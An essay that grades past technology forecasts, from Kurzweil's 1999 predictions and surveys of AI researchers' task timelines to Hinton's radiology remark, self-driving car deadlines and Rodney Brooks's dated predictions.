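Testing one person's skill at forecasting takes many predictions from that person, though one prediction each from many people can show that they disagree. Kurzweil made many predictions in his 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, which describes life in 2009, 2019, 2029 and 2099 as if the reader were already there.

Kurzweil was the first to publish a full count for 2009. Early in 2010 he told a blogger that he had made 108 predictions for 2009, of which 89 were entirely correct and 13 were "essentially correct", meaning they would come true within a few years. In *How My Predictions Are Faring*, published that October, Kurzweil (2010) counted 147 predictions for 2009 in the same book. He rated 115 entirely correct and 12 essentially correct, 86% in total, and three wrong.

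Armstrong graded ten randomly chosen predictions himself and found five more or less true, four more or less false and one he couldn't classify. To get outside opinions, he then divided the 2009 material into 172 statements for volunteers to grade as true, weakly true, cannot decide, weakly false or false. His *Assessing Kurzweil* reports the results from nine of his own volunteers and from a separate group on the volunteering site Youtopia.

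| Grader | Statements | Right | Partly right or undecided | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil, early 2010 | 108 | 94% | 3% | 3% |
| Kurzweil, October 2010 | 147 | 86% | 12% | 2% |
| Armstrong's volunteers | 172 | 42% | 12% | 46% |
| Youtopia volunteers | 172 | 30% | 13% | 57% |

Graders disagreed about how many predictions Kurzweil had made, and this affects his score. He wrote that intelligent roads would be in use, mainly for long-distance travel, and that local roads would still be mostly conventional. Armstrong counted this as two predictions. One volunteer marked the first false and the second true, so Kurzweil got half credit, for predicting that local roads would change little. A grader who treats the passage as a single prediction and requires all of it to be right would give no credit. One reader who graded that way put Kurzweil's accuracy at 10–20%, whereas Armstrong had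 found at least half of the predictions to be true.

They also disagreed about what ordinary words meant. Kurzweil had predicted that personal computers would commonly be embedded in clothing and jewelry, and he counted phones in shirt pockets and iPods clipped to sleeves as examples. He had also predicted displays that project images into the eye, and argued that he was right because a few existed. In *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism* (IEEE Spectrum, 2010), John Rennie complained that Kurzweil accused his critics of reading him too literally, then relied on his exact wording when it helped. Rennie thought some of the claims were false. Kurzweil insisted that three-dimensional chips were already common in 2009, but a market survey had projected that even by 2015 they would make up only about 6% of the semiconductor market outside memory.

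They also disagreed about dates. Kurzweil argued that the book's predictions were for decades, not particular years, so being a few years late did not make them wrong. But one chapter includes the sentence "It is now 2009," so few readers would have understood the predictions that way.

Armstrong called even a 30% success rate much better than chance, and the 2014 paper described Kurzweil's predictions, though not his own assessment of them, as "surprisingly good". But readers of Armstrong's results soon pointed out that nobody had worked out what success rate to expect by chance. The base rate for "local roads will be conventional" is close to 100%, and for self-driving cars by 2009 it was very low, so an average over both kinds of prediction is a poor measure of skill.

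### The grades for 2019

In 2020 Armstrong repeated the exercise with the book's predictions for 2019, which he divided into 105 statements. Of 46 volunteers, 34 returned grades, and 24 of those graded every statement. More than half of the 3,078 grades were "false", and about 15% were "weakly false". "True" and "weakly true" each made up about 12%.

Predictions about virtual reality fared worst. Five statements received a verdict of false from every volunteer who graded them, including the predictions that phone calls would routinely include three-dimensional images projected into the eyes and that simulated touch would be fully convincing. The statement with the best average grade was that the human underclass would still be an issue. Armstrong defended it on the grounds that many people in 1999 expected utopian changes, but it predicted only that an existing problem would persist.

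Armstrong told the volunteers to ignore how obvious or specific a prediction was, so "People will breathe oxygen" would count as true. The wording of a date could still change the rating. He gave the example of a prediction that a major pandemic would strike in 2018, driving people into quarantine and crashing the economy. This was false or weakly false because of the date, but would have been true or weakly true if the prediction had said "around 2018". Kurzweil and his critics disagreed about whether the dates throughout the book were implicitly approximate.

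Kurzweil had predicted that most meetings, and most contact between teachers and students, would take place remotely in 2019. Both predictions were false that year but, according to one reader of the results, true in 2020, during the pandemic. Armstrong had told the volunteers to ignore the effects of COVID-19. That seems right, because Kurzweil was describing normal life, and lockdowns were a temporary emergency measure.

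The percentages are shares of the grades, not of the predictions, as the programmer Dan Luu pointed out in a 2022 review of futurists. Averaging the grades for each statement and rounding makes only three of the 105 "true" and 32 "false". Luu considers the pooled figures meaningless because volunteers could skip statements. This probably made little difference for 2019, since most volunteers graded everything, and leaving out the four who skipped some statements did not noticeably change the results. Averages can also mislead, because a statement that half the volunteers call true and half call false comes out as "cannot decide". The 2009 grades are less reliable, since Luu found that all of Armstrong's volunteers together had done only about as much grading as three people covering the full list.

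### The same predictions in 2026

Some of the AI predictions that failed in 2019 look better now. Kurzweil predicted, for example, that most interaction with computers would be through gestures and spoken conversation. In 2019 a voice assistant could set a timer but could not hold much of a conversation. In 2026 people can talk to a chatbot for an hour about almost anything, so Kurzweil was right that machines would learn to converse, but his date was several years too early. He is still wrong about "most interaction", since people mostly type, tap and click, unless a tap on a phone screen counts as a gesture.

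Kurzweil also expected people to be starting relationships with "automated personalities" as companions, teachers, caretakers and lovers, as quoted in the forum post *Some of Kurzweil's predictions in 1999 about 2019*. This prediction was already arguable in 2019, when a few companion apps existed, and it is now clearly true for companions. A Gallup study of people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries, which 404 Media reported in November 2026, found that 33% had used AI as a companion.

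A third prediction was that computers would devote most of their calculations to neural networks and genetic algorithms (programs that improve by a process like natural selection). The part about neural networks has probably come true by now, given how much of the world's computing power is in AI chips, but genetic algorithms still account for very little of that power.

The prediction about computing power was more precise. The blog post *Kurzweil's bad predictions about 2019* (2019) checked Kurzweil's claim that a machine costing about $6,000 in 2019 money would perform 20 million billion calculations per second, his estimate for the human brain. An Apple desktop costing over $10,000 performed 11 trillion, less than a thousandth of that figure. Nvidia's RTX 5090, a graphics card launched in 2025 at $1,999, can perform about 3.4 million billion of the very low-precision operations used in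 AI per second. Three of them, costing about $6,000, would reach half of Kurzweil's figure in those operations, but only about a sixtieth of it in ordinary arithmetic. Kurzweil did not specify which sort of calculation he meant.

Kurzweil expected telephones that translate as people speak to be in common use by 2009, and pointed to smartphone apps released late that year as evidence. Luu marked a version of this prediction wrong and still found machine translation "comically bad" in 2022. Samsung began selling phones that translate calls live in 2024. If that counts as arrival, the ten-year forecast took 25 years to come true, a pace multiplier of 0.4.

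The book also predicted that in 2019 people would use computers mainly through virtual-reality glasses and that computers would be built from carbon nanotubes. Neither prediction has come true yet. A reader who returned to *Assessing Kurzweil* in 2020 had already noticed that Kurzweil overestimated how much hardware and biology would change, while his predictions about software were generally much better.

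### Luu's stricter grading

Luu wanted to know which methods of prediction work. To avoid choosing people whose records he already knew, he started from Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists and looked for predictions old enough to check. He graded them as written, so he marked a prediction wrong if it missed its date and did not count statements that something "may" happen. He separately considered giving credit for getting the general direction right.

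By this standard, Kurzweil got 4 of 59 predictions right, or 7%. The physicist Michio Kaku got 3% right in the part of his book that Luu read, and Patrick Dixon, who writes about the future of business, got 10%. Kurzweil's correct predictions were mostly dull, such as his prediction that cochlear implants would be widely used in 2019.

Kurzweil's 86% and Luu's 7% come from different sets of predictions. Kurzweil's figure covers the predictions for 2009 in one book, while Luu used a Wikipedia list that draws on several books and starts with a voice-activated typewriter due in 1985. Luu chose the list because an associate of Kurzweil's had cited it in support of the 86% claim. He accepts that a full survey would give a different number, but finds it extremely implausible that the number would be anywhere near 86%.

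Luu compared the futurists with some people he remembered as good forecasters. The programmer Steve Yegge made nine gradable predictions in 2004, mostly for the next five to ten years, and got 4.5 right. The economist Bryan Caplan reported winning all 23 of his bets. Luu concluded that good forecasters know their subject in depth and study their own mistakes, while the futurists applied one or two big ideas to everything. Kurzweil's was that technology improves exponentially and that the improvement itself speeds up.

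The explanation is plausible, but the comparison is uneven. Luu admits that choosing forecasters from memory risks picking out the lucky ones. Yegge predicted moderate changes in his own industry and Caplan mostly bets against other people's wild claims, so neither tried to describe the whole world twenty years ahead.

### Late, or wrong?

Yegge's score rises from 4.5 out of 9 to between 7 and 8 with credit for getting the direction right. Luu objects to giving such credit without saying so, which he calls "rounding up". Luu criticises Holden Karnofsky, then at the funder Open Philanthropy, for counting "weakly true" grades as successes and describing Kurzweil's record as between mediocre and fine.

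A generous enough grader can turn almost any late prediction into a success. Armstrong noted that many of Kurzweil's predictions are "once true, always true", so the score should rise as the years pass, whether or not Kurzweil had any insight. Some readers had suggested that the 2009 predictions were mostly right by 2019. If so, there are at least two different claims to check. The 2019 predictions might be mostly right by 2029, if Kurzweil is always ten years early, or by 2039, if everything takes twice as long as he expects.

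Forecasters can also move the date themselves. In 2001 Kurzweil wrote that within ten years, medical progress would be adding more than a year to life expectancy every year. By 2016 he was predicting this for 2029, 13 years away instead of ten. Pessimists do this too. The biologist Paul Ehrlich predicted in 1968 that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the 1970s, and later changed this to "1970s and 1980s".

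Rennie tested generous readings of predictions by asking whether they were already true when the forecaster made them. In February 2005, Kurzweil told an audience that computers would disappear by 2010, because they would be so small that people would have them in their clothes and surroundings. If "disappear" is read loosely, smartphones and tablets seem to fulfil this prediction. But on that reading it was already true when he made it, because BlackBerrys and other smartphones were on sale and some of the audience probably had them in their pockets.

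Correctly predicting a direction can still deserve credit if people doubted it at the time. The reader who praised Kurzweil's software predictions argued that nobody in 1999 would have foreseen today's speech recognition and translation just by extending trends in the methods of the time. Judging how much credit is due would require knowing which of the predictions other people agreed with in 1999. One reader of Armstrong's results, who was in high school when the book came out, remembered marking in the margins which predictions they agreed with, and promised to check whether the copy was still at home.

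## AI researchers' dates for specific tasks, surveyed from 2016 on

In May and June 2016, Katja Grace and four colleagues asked many AI researchers when AI would be able to do each of 32 narrow tasks, from folding laundry to writing a bestseller. They fixed the list of tasks before anyone knew the outcomes. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* reports the researchers' answers.

The 352 respondents were about a fifth of those invited. All had published the year before at NeurIPS or ICML, the field's two main conferences. Half of them estimated how many years it would take for each task to have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible. As in the later surveys, "feasible" meant that one of the best-resourced labs could do the task within a year if it chose to. The median answers were 1, 3 and 5.5 years for winning the World Series of Poker, and 10, 50 and 90 years for proving theorems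 good enough for top mathematics journals. Fifteen of the 32 tasks had a 50% date exactly ten years away, which suggests that many people settled for a round number.

### The score after six and a half years

Levermore (2023), a researcher at the think tank Rethink Priorities, checked the forecasts in February 2023. He counted a task as feasible if an AI system had publicly done it by then. Because "feasible" gives a lab a year to build the system, he compared his count with the researchers' forecasts for the first five and a half years. Those forecasts implied that AI would manage about nine of the tasks. Levermore judged that it had managed ten, including poker, transcribing speech and writing simple Python programs.

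The researchers' Brier score was 0.21. Levermore calculated it by rounding each forecast down to the nearest stated probability, so a task with a 10% chance by year 3 and a 50% chance by year 10 counted as 10%. The score worsened to 0.26 or 0.27 (he gives both figures) when he made every date 1.5 times later, and to 0.29 when he made every date 1.5 times sooner. On average, then, the researchers had the speed of progress about right.

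Levermore also shuffled the forecasts, giving each task the dates that researchers had given to another task. The shuffled forecasts scored worse, at 0.31. Shuffling doesn't change how much progress the researchers expected overall, only which tasks they expected first, so the result suggests that they knew something about the order in which AI would achieve the tasks as well as the dates.

However, he shuffled only once and got an unlucky result. Under his rounding rule, the average score over all possible shuffles is 0.27, and about one shuffle in nine does at least as well as the researchers did. Giving every task the same 28% chance, based only on the researchers' expected total of nine successes, would have scored 0.216, against 0.213 for the researchers before rounding. The researchers probably knew something about the order in which tasks would be achieved, but the results on these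 32 tasks are only weak evidence of it.

The score also depends on how individual tasks are judged. Counting one more task with a 10% forecast as done would raise the score by 0.025, and counting two more would make it worse than the 0.25 that anyone gets by answering 50% to everything. At least one verdict is debatable. Levermore decided that AI had not yet beaten professional game testers at all Atari games, but *Forecasting AI Progress: Evidence from a Survey of Machine Learning Researchers* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) counts that task as achieved in March 2020, when DeepMind published a program called Agent57. Levermore admitted that his verdicts were somewhat subjective and put the true number of successes between 7 and 15. Labs may also have had undisclosed systems, in which case he counted too few.

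Most of the researchers' penalty came from forecasting dates that were too late. AI had already achieved six tasks that were scored as 10% forecasts, and these account for about 70% of the total penalty. Four of the six involved language or code: writing Python, transcribing speech and answering two kinds of question. Levermore concluded that AI had progressed faster than the researchers expected in text and coding, and more slowly in games and robotics.

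### The same tasks in December 2026

That gap has widened since, mostly because of mathematics. These are some of the tasks that Levermore marked as unmet:

| Task | 2016 median date | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Write a high-school history essay that gets high marks | 2023 | Met in 2023 |
| Translate as well as an untrained bilingual person | 2023 | Met by 2024 |
| Match the best students in the Putnam mathematics competition | 2051 | Met in 2025 |
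| Prove theorems publishable in top journals | 2066 | Met in 2026, if people may choose the theorems |
| Compose a song good enough for the US top forty | 2026 | Disputed |
| Handle telephone banking as well as people do | 2022 | Disputed |
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop worker | Late 2021 | Years late |
| Beat the best players at StarCraft II, from video of the screen | 2021 | Apparently unmet |
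| Beat the best players at new levels of Angry Birds | 2020 | Apparently unmet |

AI achieved the essay task almost exactly when forecast. Two weeks after Levermore's post, OpenAI released GPT-4, which got the top grade on the US Advanced Placement exam in American history, which includes essays. In 2024, a comparison of GPT-4 with professional translators found that it made about as many errors as the junior ones. The 2016 translation task required only that AI match an untrained bilingual person.

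In November 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that its model DeepSeekMath-V2 had scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, a mathematics contest for North American undergraduates in which the best student had scored 90. Researchers had expected this to take 35 years, but it took about nine and a half, a pace multiplier of 3.7.

Proving publishable theorems had the latest median date on the list. By July 2026, according to Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath*, AI systems had made significant contributions to research mathematics on their own. Its example is the unit distance problem, which asks how many pairs in a set of points can be exactly one unit apart. On 6 October OpenAI announced solutions to more than a hundred open problems. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), the mathematician Roman Sauer writes that two of the solutions, to very different problems,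 used a technique from his own papers, and he calls these solutions "deeply creative". The 2016 task also required the machine to think up the theorems. Whether AI has met that requirement is harder to judge, because OpenAI's system worked on problems that people had posed.

Whether AI can do the songwriting task is disputed because chart success can mean several things. In November 2025 an AI-generated country song, "Walk My Walk", reached number one on Billboard's chart of country downloads, but a song can top that chart with a few thousand sales. The telephone banking task is disputed because banks use voice bots with mixed results. In August 2025 the Commonwealth Bank of Australia reversed its decision to cut 45 customer-service jobs after its bot failed to reduce the workload.

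Folding laundry is the task on which AI is most clearly late. By 2025, robots from several companies could fold clothes unaided, but more slowly than a practised person. The other two robotics tasks, assembling any LEGO set and outrunning the fastest people over five kilometres, had median forecasts of ten years, so they were not due until mid-2026. Even if both are still unmet, they are not yet late by much.

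The unmet game milestones are weaker evidence of slow progress than the unmet laundry milestone. Several well-funded companies are trying to build robots that fold clothes, but few labs still care about Angry Birds. DeepMind largely moved on to other problems after its AlphaStar system reached the top league of StarCraft II players in 2019. Researchers had forecast what a leading lab *could* do within a year if it chose to, which nobody can check for a game the leading labs have stopped trying to win.

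This uncertainty has a large effect on the score. Under Levermore's rounding, researchers gave nine tasks a 90% chance of being achieved by mid-2026, the ten-year mark. Only four of those are clearly done: winning at poker, sorting long lists, grouping unfamiliar objects and answering factual questions. The other five are laundry, telephone banking and three games. Researchers gave four tasks a 10% chance or less, and two of those, the Putnam and the theorems, have been achieved. The remaining 19 tasks were at 50%, so each scores 0.25 whatever the verdict on the songs. The overall Brier score is therefore about 0.33, worse than answering 50% to everything. But if a leading lab could have done all five of the tasks not clearly done within a year of trying, the score would be 0.20.

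### Asking for a year or asking for a probability

Levermore scored only half the respondents. The others had given the probability that each task would be feasible within 10, 20 and 50 years, and none of those dates had arrived by 2023.

The two formats should produce the same forecasts. Someone who thinks AI has an even chance of producing a top forty song within ten years should answer "ten years" in one format and "50%" in the other. But respondents who named a year gave a median of ten years, while those who gave a probability put the chance within ten years at 27.5%. Such differences between equivalent questions are called *framing effects*. Grace and colleagues found another in 2023, when respondents who gave probabilities for fixed years put human-level AI twice as far away as those who named years.

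The effect is less regular for narrow tasks. In Levermore's comparison of ten, asking for probabilities produced a later forecast for five, the same forecast for three and an earlier one for two. Nobody knows which format is more accurate. The song task could now provide a small test, because ten years have passed. If no AI song is good enough, the people who said 27.5% get a Brier score of 0.08 and the others get 0.25, where lower is better. If one is good enough, the 27.5% group gets 0.53 and the others still get 0.25.

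The choice also changes how accurate the forecasts look. Levermore, using only the respondents who named years, reports a median of mid-2019 for poker, which is when an AI called Pluribus beat top professionals. Zhang and colleagues combined both groups from the same survey and got a median of mid-2021, so by their median AI reached the milestone two years early. For the Atari games, Levermore's median is 2026 and theirs is late 2033.

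Part of that difference comes from the analysis rather than the framing, because Zhang and colleagues fitted a probability curve to each person's three answers and then combined the curves. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, points out that both steps involve judgment calls. A headline such as "researchers expect this by 2033" therefore depends partly on choices that the surveyed researchers never saw.

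### Expected and observed milestones

In late 2019 Zhang and colleagues ran a similar survey and analysed forecasts from 296 researchers. They also surveyed the 2016 respondents again, and matched 49 people's new answers to their earlier ones.

They changed the question about narrow tasks, asking when someone would achieve each one and make it public instead of when it would be feasible. This is easier to check. The dates moved earlier for 13 of the 18 repeated tasks, although one would expect later dates because the new condition is harder for AI to satisfy. The dates moved 12 years earlier for proving theorems fit for top journals, 29 years earlier for the Putnam, and from 2059 to 2034 for writing a *New York Times* bestseller. For mathematics, at least, these revisions went in the right direction.

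Zhang and colleagues then added up the probabilities to see how many milestones each group had expected by the start of 2022:

| Survey | Milestones expected by January 2022 | Range consistent with the forecasts | Milestones achieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 3.92 | 1 to 7 | 2 |
| 2019 | 1.65 | 0 to 4 | 1 |

Both groups expected more successes than occurred, but chance could explain the difference. The test is too weak to show much, because the 2016 forecasts would have passed it with anywhere from one to seven successes.

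Levermore found ten successes only fourteen months later, which made the researchers look slightly too cautious rather than slightly too hopeful. He assessed all 32 tasks using his own reading of "feasible", and OpenAI had released ChatGPT in between. Zhang and colleagues thought several of the tasks might already be feasible or close to it.

The 2019 respondents gave the Atari task a 50% chance of being achieved by 2024, but DeepMind published Agent57, which achieved it, five or six months after they answered.

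### The surveys of 2022 and 2023

The next survey ran from June to August 2022, a few months before ChatGPT's release. Its 738 respondents gave AI an even chance of being able to write simple Python code, from a specification and some examples, by about 2027. Levermore dated this achievement to six months after the survey closed. But GitHub had started selling Copilot, an AI tool that writes code from a description, in June 2022, so the task was arguably feasible while people were still answering. The respondents also expected AI to take a few years to write a good high-school history essay, and GPT-4 could do so by March 2023.

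Grace and colleagues repeated the survey in October 2023, when each respondent gave dates for four tasks out of 39. Of the 32 tasks also in the 2022 survey, 21 got earlier dates and 11 got later ones, with an average shift of one year earlier. Because more than a year had passed between the surveys, the average forecast wait fell by about two years.

Grace and colleagues followed 18 tasks across the surveys, and respondents gave later dates for 15 of them in 2022 and 2023 than in 2016, despite the progress in between. This may be partly because Grace and colleagues kept tasks on the list that AI had already done. They fitted each person's answers with a curve that starts on the day of the survey, so the 50% date always falls in the future. The 2023 survey therefore produced a future date for poker, which AI had won in 2019. A date that moved later for this reason doesn't show that researchers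 had become more pessimistic.

By contrast, the median forecast for when AI would write a bestselling novel moved earlier. It was 2046 in Levermore's table for 2016, 2034 in the 2019 survey, and before 2030 in the 2023 survey, according to Gizmodo's *Researchers Say There’s a 5% Chance That AI Will Cause Human Extinction*.

Only six of the 39 tasks had a 50% date more than ten years away in 2023:

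| Task | Years until a 50% chance |
|---|---|
| Work out the equations governing a virtual world | 12 |
| Replicate a high-quality machine-learning paper | 12 |
| Install the electrical wiring in a new home | 17 |
| Research and write a high-quality machine-learning paper | 19 |
| Prove theorems publishable in top mathematics journals | 22 |
| Solve a long-standing problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem | 27 |

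The researchers thus expected a machine to wire a house ten years before one solved a famous mathematics problem. That order was wrong, since a machine has solved the problem and no robot is publicly known to be able to wire a house. The answers were also hard to reconcile with each other, since researchers in the same survey gave machines an even chance of doing *every* task better than people by 2047, three years before the date for the mathematics problem.

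### Forecasts about famous mathematics problems

The Millennium Prize problems are seven famous mathematics problems, and in 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars for a solution to each. Mathematicians later solved one, the Poincaré conjecture, without AI. The other six became a popular test for forecasters because few people would dispute how hard they are.

AI Impacts surveyed researchers in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. The median date for AI solving an unsolved problem of this kind was about 2054, according to Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. That was about four years later than in the 2023 survey, although AI had become much better at mathematics during the year.

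Other forecasters expected it sooner, though some of them were answering an easier question. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel for the chance that AI would solve or substantially help to solve a Millennium problem. Todd, a writer on AI who joined the panel that August, has published his own estimate. Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem?* (2024) is stricter because it requires the AI to work independently and the solution to be published in a peer-reviewed journal.

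| Forecasters | Date of forecast | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers | October 2023 | 50% by 2050 |
| AI researchers | December 2024 | 50% by about 2054 |
| 17 Metaculus users | As of June 2026 | 50% by December 2035 |
| Experts on the panel | 2025 | 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030, 60% by 2040 |
| Todd | 2025 | 7% by December 2027 |

In September 2026, OpenAI's AI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which is about the equations for fluid flow. The researchers surveyed in December 2024 had forecast that such a result would take about 29 years. It took less than two, roughly a seventeenth of the forecast time. The Riemann hypothesis followed on 20 November. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) reports that Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee, proved it with the company's internal Claude models. *Shaping the Future of Mathematics with AI* (Brune and van Erven, 2026) lists both among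 several long-standing problems that people resolved that year with substantial help from AI.

The panel's 10% forecast for 2027 gets a Brier score of 0.81, and Todd's 7% gets 0.86. A single surprise does not prove either forecast unreasonable. The panel's experts, its superforecasters and the public all gave similar probabilities, so asking a different group would not have helped much. Forecasters disagreed more within groups than between them. A quarter of the experts gave at least an even chance by 2030, and their view now looks much better than the median.

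The Metaculus forecast is harder to grade. A proof announced in September can't settle the question until a journal publishes it, and people could argue about whether an AI "operating independently" produced the Riemann proof, since Alpöge worked on it with the models. Forecasters who expected AI to find a proof quickly but journals to take years to publish it could reasonably have given a later date.

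Todd names Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, as one of the few people who foresaw the progress in mathematics. Schmidt made his forecast in July 2025, and the AI critic Gary Marcus called it "pure fantasy". One success doesn't prove skill, but most experts at the time would have expected the forecast to fail.

Some people had treated these problems as a warning sign without giving a date. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson recalls in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors* (2026) that twenty years earlier, he and even his most sceptical colleagues thought there would be many signs before AI could take over the world. One sign they named was AI solving Millennium problems, which would be the time to panic. This was a prediction about the order of events, and the first part has now come true. Aaronson complains that people who once denied AI could do such things now insist that nobody ever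 denied it, and pick a new sign to wait for.

Todd gives two reasons for his mistake. AI improved on hard test problems faster than he expected, and he thought there might be a large gap between solving problems with known answers and having new ideas. The researchers surveyed in 2016 seem to have believed in the same gap. They forecast that AI would take 15 years to go from succeeding at the Putnam, whose questions have known answers, to proving theorems fit for top journals, but it took less than one.

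## Public deadlines since 2016: driverless cars, robots and radiology

While AI researchers gave probabilities in surveys, several prominent people publicly named dates, and some of them sounded certain. Most of those dates have passed.

### Hinton on radiologists

Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks who later won a Nobel Prize, told the 2016 conference Machine Learning and the Market for Intelligence that "people should stop training radiologists now". He called it "completely obvious" that "within five years deep learning is going to do better than radiologists". He then allowed that "it might be ten years", according to the podcast Data Skeptic. The economist Joshua Gans, who was there, recalls that neither of the AI researchers on stage with Hinton objected.

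Gans separates Hinton's prediction, which was about what the technology could do, from his advice, which also assumed that hospitals would need fewer radiologists. Hospitals have needed more, and by 2025 the Mayo Clinic in Minnesota had 400 radiologists, 55% more than in 2016, according to Radiology Business' *NY Times revisits Nobel Prize winner's prediction AI will render radiologists obsolete*. If AI had taken over the whole job, the advice would have made sense even with the ten-year date, because medical training takes so long. A doctor who was in college when Hinton made the remark was still in the second year of residency when writing about it in The New Republic in 2024.

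The prediction itself is harder to grade. In the forum thread *Does anyone know of any AI-related predictions by Hinton?*, one commenter took it to mean that by November 2026, when the ten years end, deep learning should be able to replace radiologists completely, apart from any legal requirement for a trained doctor. That has not happened. But "do better than radiologists" could also mean only that AI reads scans better, and Hinton did not say which scans or how to compare AI with radiologists. Another commenter replied that much of radiology is surgery guided by images, which is harder to automate.

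In May 2025 Hinton said that he had spoken too broadly, had meant only image analysis, and had been wrong about the timing but not the direction, according to AuntMinnie's *Hinton acknowledges mistake in predicting AI replacement of radiologists*. He gave fuller reasons a year later in an interview, Big Technology's *He Predicted AI Would Wipe Out Radiologists* (2026). He said that AI helps radiologists read scans faster, which makes scans cheaper, so doctors order more of them. He had also based his idea of the job on a former student who did not much like people and spent his days reading scans, whereas most radiologists also do other work, such as discussing treatments. Hinton still expects AI to read nearly all scans "in the end", but this forecast, unlike his original one, has no deadline.

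He deserves little credit for predicting that AI would get better at reading scans. Deep learning was already improving quickly at recognising images in 2016, so few people would have bet against it. The informative parts of his claim were the five-year deadline and the effect on jobs, and he was wrong about both.

### Dates for self-driving cars

On 16 August 2016 Ford announced "its intent to have a high-volume, fully autonomous SAE level 4-capable" vehicle for ride sharing in 2021 (press release reprinted by Electrek, 2016). A level 4 car never needs a person to take over but, unlike a level 5 car, may be limited to certain areas or weather. The following January, Ford's chief executive, Mark Fields, repeated the date and said that the car would have no steering wheel or gas pedal (Lui, 2017, *Ford Wants Its Own Fully Self-Driving Car by 2021*). Ford closed its self-driving venture, Argo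 AI, in 2022 without having built such a car in volume.

Elon Musk, who runs Tesla, has made many more of these claims:

| Date of claim | What Musk said would happen | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| October 2014 | People could "go to sleep and wake up at your destination" | 2023 |
| October 2015 | "Full autonomy in about three years" | 2018 |
| October 2016 | A Tesla would drive from Los Angeles to New York without anyone touching the controls | End of 2017 |
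| February 2019 | A Tesla would drive its owner anywhere "without an intervention" | End of 2019 |
| April 2019 | "Over a million robotaxis on the road" | 2020 |
| July 2020 | Tesla would have the basic functions for level 5 | End of 2020 |
| January 2021 | Teslas would drive more reliably than people | End of 2021 |
| May 2023 | Full autonomy was "gonna happen this year" | End of 2023 |
| April 2025 | People could sleep in their Teslas in many US cities | End of 2025 |

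Tesla missed all nine deadlines. Musk's first forecast was his most cautious, and a year later he had brought the date forward by five years. Every year from 2019 to 2023, he predicted that some version of full self-driving would arrive by year's end, so he doesn't seem to have adjusted for his earlier misses. In February 2019 he added, "I would say that I am certain of that" (quoted in Safe Home Alabama's *Elon Musk Doubled Down on a Bold Claim He Made*). Taken literally, that is a 100% forecast, and because it was wrong, it gets the worst possible score. Musk said the update depended on regulators, but Tesla didn't have the technology ready either.

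Brooks has kept a list of 20 predictions about self-driving cars that other executives had made by 2017. Eighteen were due by the end of 2025. He writes in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026) that none of those 18 had come true, though his definition of self-driving is strict.

Driverless taxis are now an ordinary service in some American cities. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, was open to the public in 14 American cities by September 2026 (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). In October it added nearly 250 square miles to its service areas within a week (Lambert, 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*). It now provides more than 500,000 paid rides a week. Tesla began running some taxis with no staff on board in January 2026 and now does so in eight areas of Texas and Florida. In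 early December it had 1,958 vehicles registered for driverless use in Texas, about 0.2% of the million that Musk had promised for 2020.

Driverless cars therefore exist, in fleets that companies operate within chosen areas, but nobody in the United States can yet buy a car that will drive them to work while they sleep. If Waymo's service in 2026 counts as what Ford described, Ford's five-year forecast took ten years to come true, a pace multiplier of 0.5.

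### Brooks's list of 1 January 2018

Brooks published his own dates in *My Dated Predictions* (Brooks, 2018), where he argued that people underestimate how long a technology takes to spread after someone first demonstrates it. He promised to review the list every year until 2050, when he will be 95. These are some of the main entries on taxis, robots and AI:

| Prediction | Brooks's date | Position in 2026 |
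|---|---|---|
| A driverless taxi service in a major US city, with fixed stops and limits on weather and hours | No earlier than 2021 | Arrived in 2022, if remote help is allowed |
| Such services in 10 major US cities | No earlier than 2025 | Arrived in 2026, if remote help is allowed |
| Such services in 50 of the 100 biggest US cities | No earlier than 2028 | Not yet |
| A driverless taxi service with no fixed stops | No earlier than 2032 | Arrived in 2024, if remote help is allowed |
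| A "next big thing" in AI beyond deep learning | No earlier than 2023, and by 2027 | Brooks counts language models, in 2023 |
| A conversational agent with long-term context that does not repeat itself | Lab demo no earlier than 2023, in use in 2025 | Brooks says he was too optimistic |
| A robot that can get around almost any US home | Lab demo no earlier than 2026, affordable product no earlier than 2035 | No demo by July, according to Brooks |
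| A robot that gives old people several kinds of physical help | No earlier than 2028 | Not yet |
| A robot that seems as intelligent, attentive and faithful as a dog | No earlier than 2048 | Open |
| A robot that understands people's existence as a six-year-old does | Not in my lifetime | Open |

Brooks (2023) grades his own predictions by colour in *Predictions Scorecard, 2023 January 01*. He marks a deadline green if the event happens in time, and a no-earlier-than date green if the event has not happened before that year begins. He marks a date red if he was too pessimistic and blue if he was too optimistic. By January 2023 he had 14 green dates and one red.

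In January 2026 Brooks judged that his predictions had "held up pretty well" but had been slightly too optimistic overall. Many of his misses were too optimistic. In 2018 he had hoped that somebody would by now have demonstrated a robot that carries a parcel from a van into a house, and nobody has. He thought a major city somewhere would ban human drivers from a large area by 2031, and now says this prediction is "in grave danger". He gave 2027 as the earliest year in which electric cars could make up 30% of US car sales. Some readers called him a pessimist, but the share in 2025 was below 8.5%.

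Language models surprised him, although he had predicted that there would be a next big thing and that somebody had probably already published papers about it. The key paper on the transformer, the design behind today's language models, had appeared in June 2017. In January 2026 he answered "No and yes" to the question of whether he had seen these models coming, and said he had been lucky on the date. At the start of 2023, when ChatGPT was already out, he still thought the next big thing might be neuro-symbolic AI, which combines neural networks with explicit rules.

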